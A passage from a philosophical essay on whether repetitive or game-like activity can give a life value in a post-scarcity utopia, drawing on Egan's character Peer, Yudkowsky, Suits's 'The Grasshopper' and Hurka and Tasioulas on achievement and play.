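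The emphasis on learning also oddly implies that forgetting could improve a life, by letting someone learn the same things again. One commenter on *Complex Novelty* would be happy to delete some memories and enjoy familiar things as if they were new. Suppose Peer forgot everything he knew about carpentry each evening. He would learn something from every table leg he made, but it is hard to believe his life would be much better. So if Peer is missing something, it is probably progress over his life as a whole.

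Peer can partly defend himself against that charge too. His exoself chose his vocations at random, and a commenter who had read the novel points out that table legs just happened to come after mathematics, opera and neuroscience. Peer had not exhausted everything better, as Yudkowsky implies, and his next vocation may be harder. He has learned an enormous amount over the centuries, although he may not be building on it.

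Other commenters defend the carpentry. One asks whether Yudkowsky wouldn't make even four legs so that he could have a table, and says that people can enjoy making things without justifying every action by what it teaches them. Another knows a professor of mathematics who has made many archery bows and still finds it fun. These are good examples of how repetition can be part of a good life, but weaker evidence that it could fill one, since the professor also has mathematics.

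Yudkowsky's alternative isn't obviously more purposeful either. Once machines have solved every problem that matters, someone who wants a challenge will have to invent one. One commenter can't see why solving another irrelevant mathematical problem would be better than turning another table leg. In the interview with Bi, Bostrom suggests that people might save some real mysteries for later, like bottles of rare champagne. But if a machine could reveal the answer at any time, researchers would be choosing to remain ignorant, just as golfers choose to use a club.

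### The value of unnecessary obstacles

Bernard Suits thought voluntary difficulties could be the best thing in life. In *The Grasshopper* (1978; third edition 2014), he takes the side of the grasshopper in Aesop's fable, who played all summer while the ant worked. He defines playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

Thomas Hurka explains the definition in his half of *Games and the Good* (2006), written with John Tasioulas. A player has a goal we could describe without mentioning the game, such as standing on top of a mountain. The rules forbid the easiest way of achieving it, such as taking a helicopter. The player accepts the rules because they make the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine isn't playing a game, since he would rather have the machine.

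Suits argues that if people could have every useful thing without effort, they would mainly play games, and that playing games is therefore the ideal of existence. One of his characters could order a house by telepathy but builds it himself because carpentry takes more skill. Peer is probably playing a game in this sense too, because a simulated man doesn't need a lathe to fill a simulated warehouse.

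Suits's conclusion is too strong. People might play games in utopia because nothing needed doing, and still get more from friendship or from understanding the world. Christopher Yorke, who wrote the critical dissertation *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay* (2018), has also posed a dilemma. If utopian games were like ours, they wouldn't keep immortals interested for ever. If they were very different, we couldn't know what they were like, so we would have no reason to aim for that life. Editing tastes could solve the first problem, because people could make themselves love chess for ever. But they could do the same with almost any other activity, so games would no longer be special.

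Hurka also rejects the claim that games are the supreme good, but he thinks playing them well is good in itself. Since getting a ball into a hole is a trivial goal, the value must come from how the player does it. Hurka argues that achieving something difficult is good, whatever the goal. Just as a person who knows something has made her mind match the world, a person who achieves something has made the world match her mind.

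He illustrates this with a scoring system. Each goal a person achieves scores 1 point, plus 1 for every other goal she achieved as a means to it. Seven unconnected achievements score 7. But suppose she achieves one main goal by way of two intermediate goals, each of which takes two smaller steps. The main goal scores 7, the intermediate goals score 3 each and the four steps score 1 each, for a total of 17.

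On this version, Peer's target of 200,000 table legs would score 200,001, since every leg is a means to it. But Hurka suggests that we could count only different *kinds* of subordinate goal. If the legs are much alike, the target would score 2, while a theorem that required a dozen kinds of step would score 13. He also allows that we might deny significant value to achievements made up of repetitive steps. Otherwise each leg would still add a point of its own, 200,000 in all.

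Hurka therefore gives a reason, missing from Yudkowsky's argument, why repetition might make Peer's work less valuable regardless of what Peer wants. Only people who think achievement is good in itself will accept this reason, so hedonists will not. Even for those who accept it, Peer's enjoyment is still good for him.

Hurka adds that if difficulty is good, it is also good to love an activity *because* it is difficult. Editing someone's tastes could give them this love, though they would still have to do the difficult thing. So it matters what the edit makes someone love about an activity. If the running pill made the woman love the challenge of running faster, she would gain something, on Hurka's view, that she wouldn't gain from merely liking the rhythm of her feet. But Hurka isn't sure how much purely physical difficulty is worth, and he wonders why people admire weightlifting but not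 pie-eating contests.

Tasioulas thinks the main good in games is play itself, not achievement. That seems to explain better why people enjoy jigsaw puzzles, and it supports a more favorable view of Peer, who turns table legs because he loves doing it, however easy it has become. *Games and the Good Life* raises objections to both accounts but accepts that each gets something right.

Hurka admits that a life of games would lack one important good. A doctor in utopia could perform all the procedures of medicine as a game. But if pressing a button could have cured her patients, her work wouldn't have the extra value of curing people who would otherwise have stayed ill. For the same reason, he thinks we should admire Nelson Mandela more than Tiger Woods. An edit could make the doctor love her game, or even forget about the button, but her patients still wouldn't need her. Hurka nevertheless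 thinks utopia could be better on balance than any world in which people still needed doctors.
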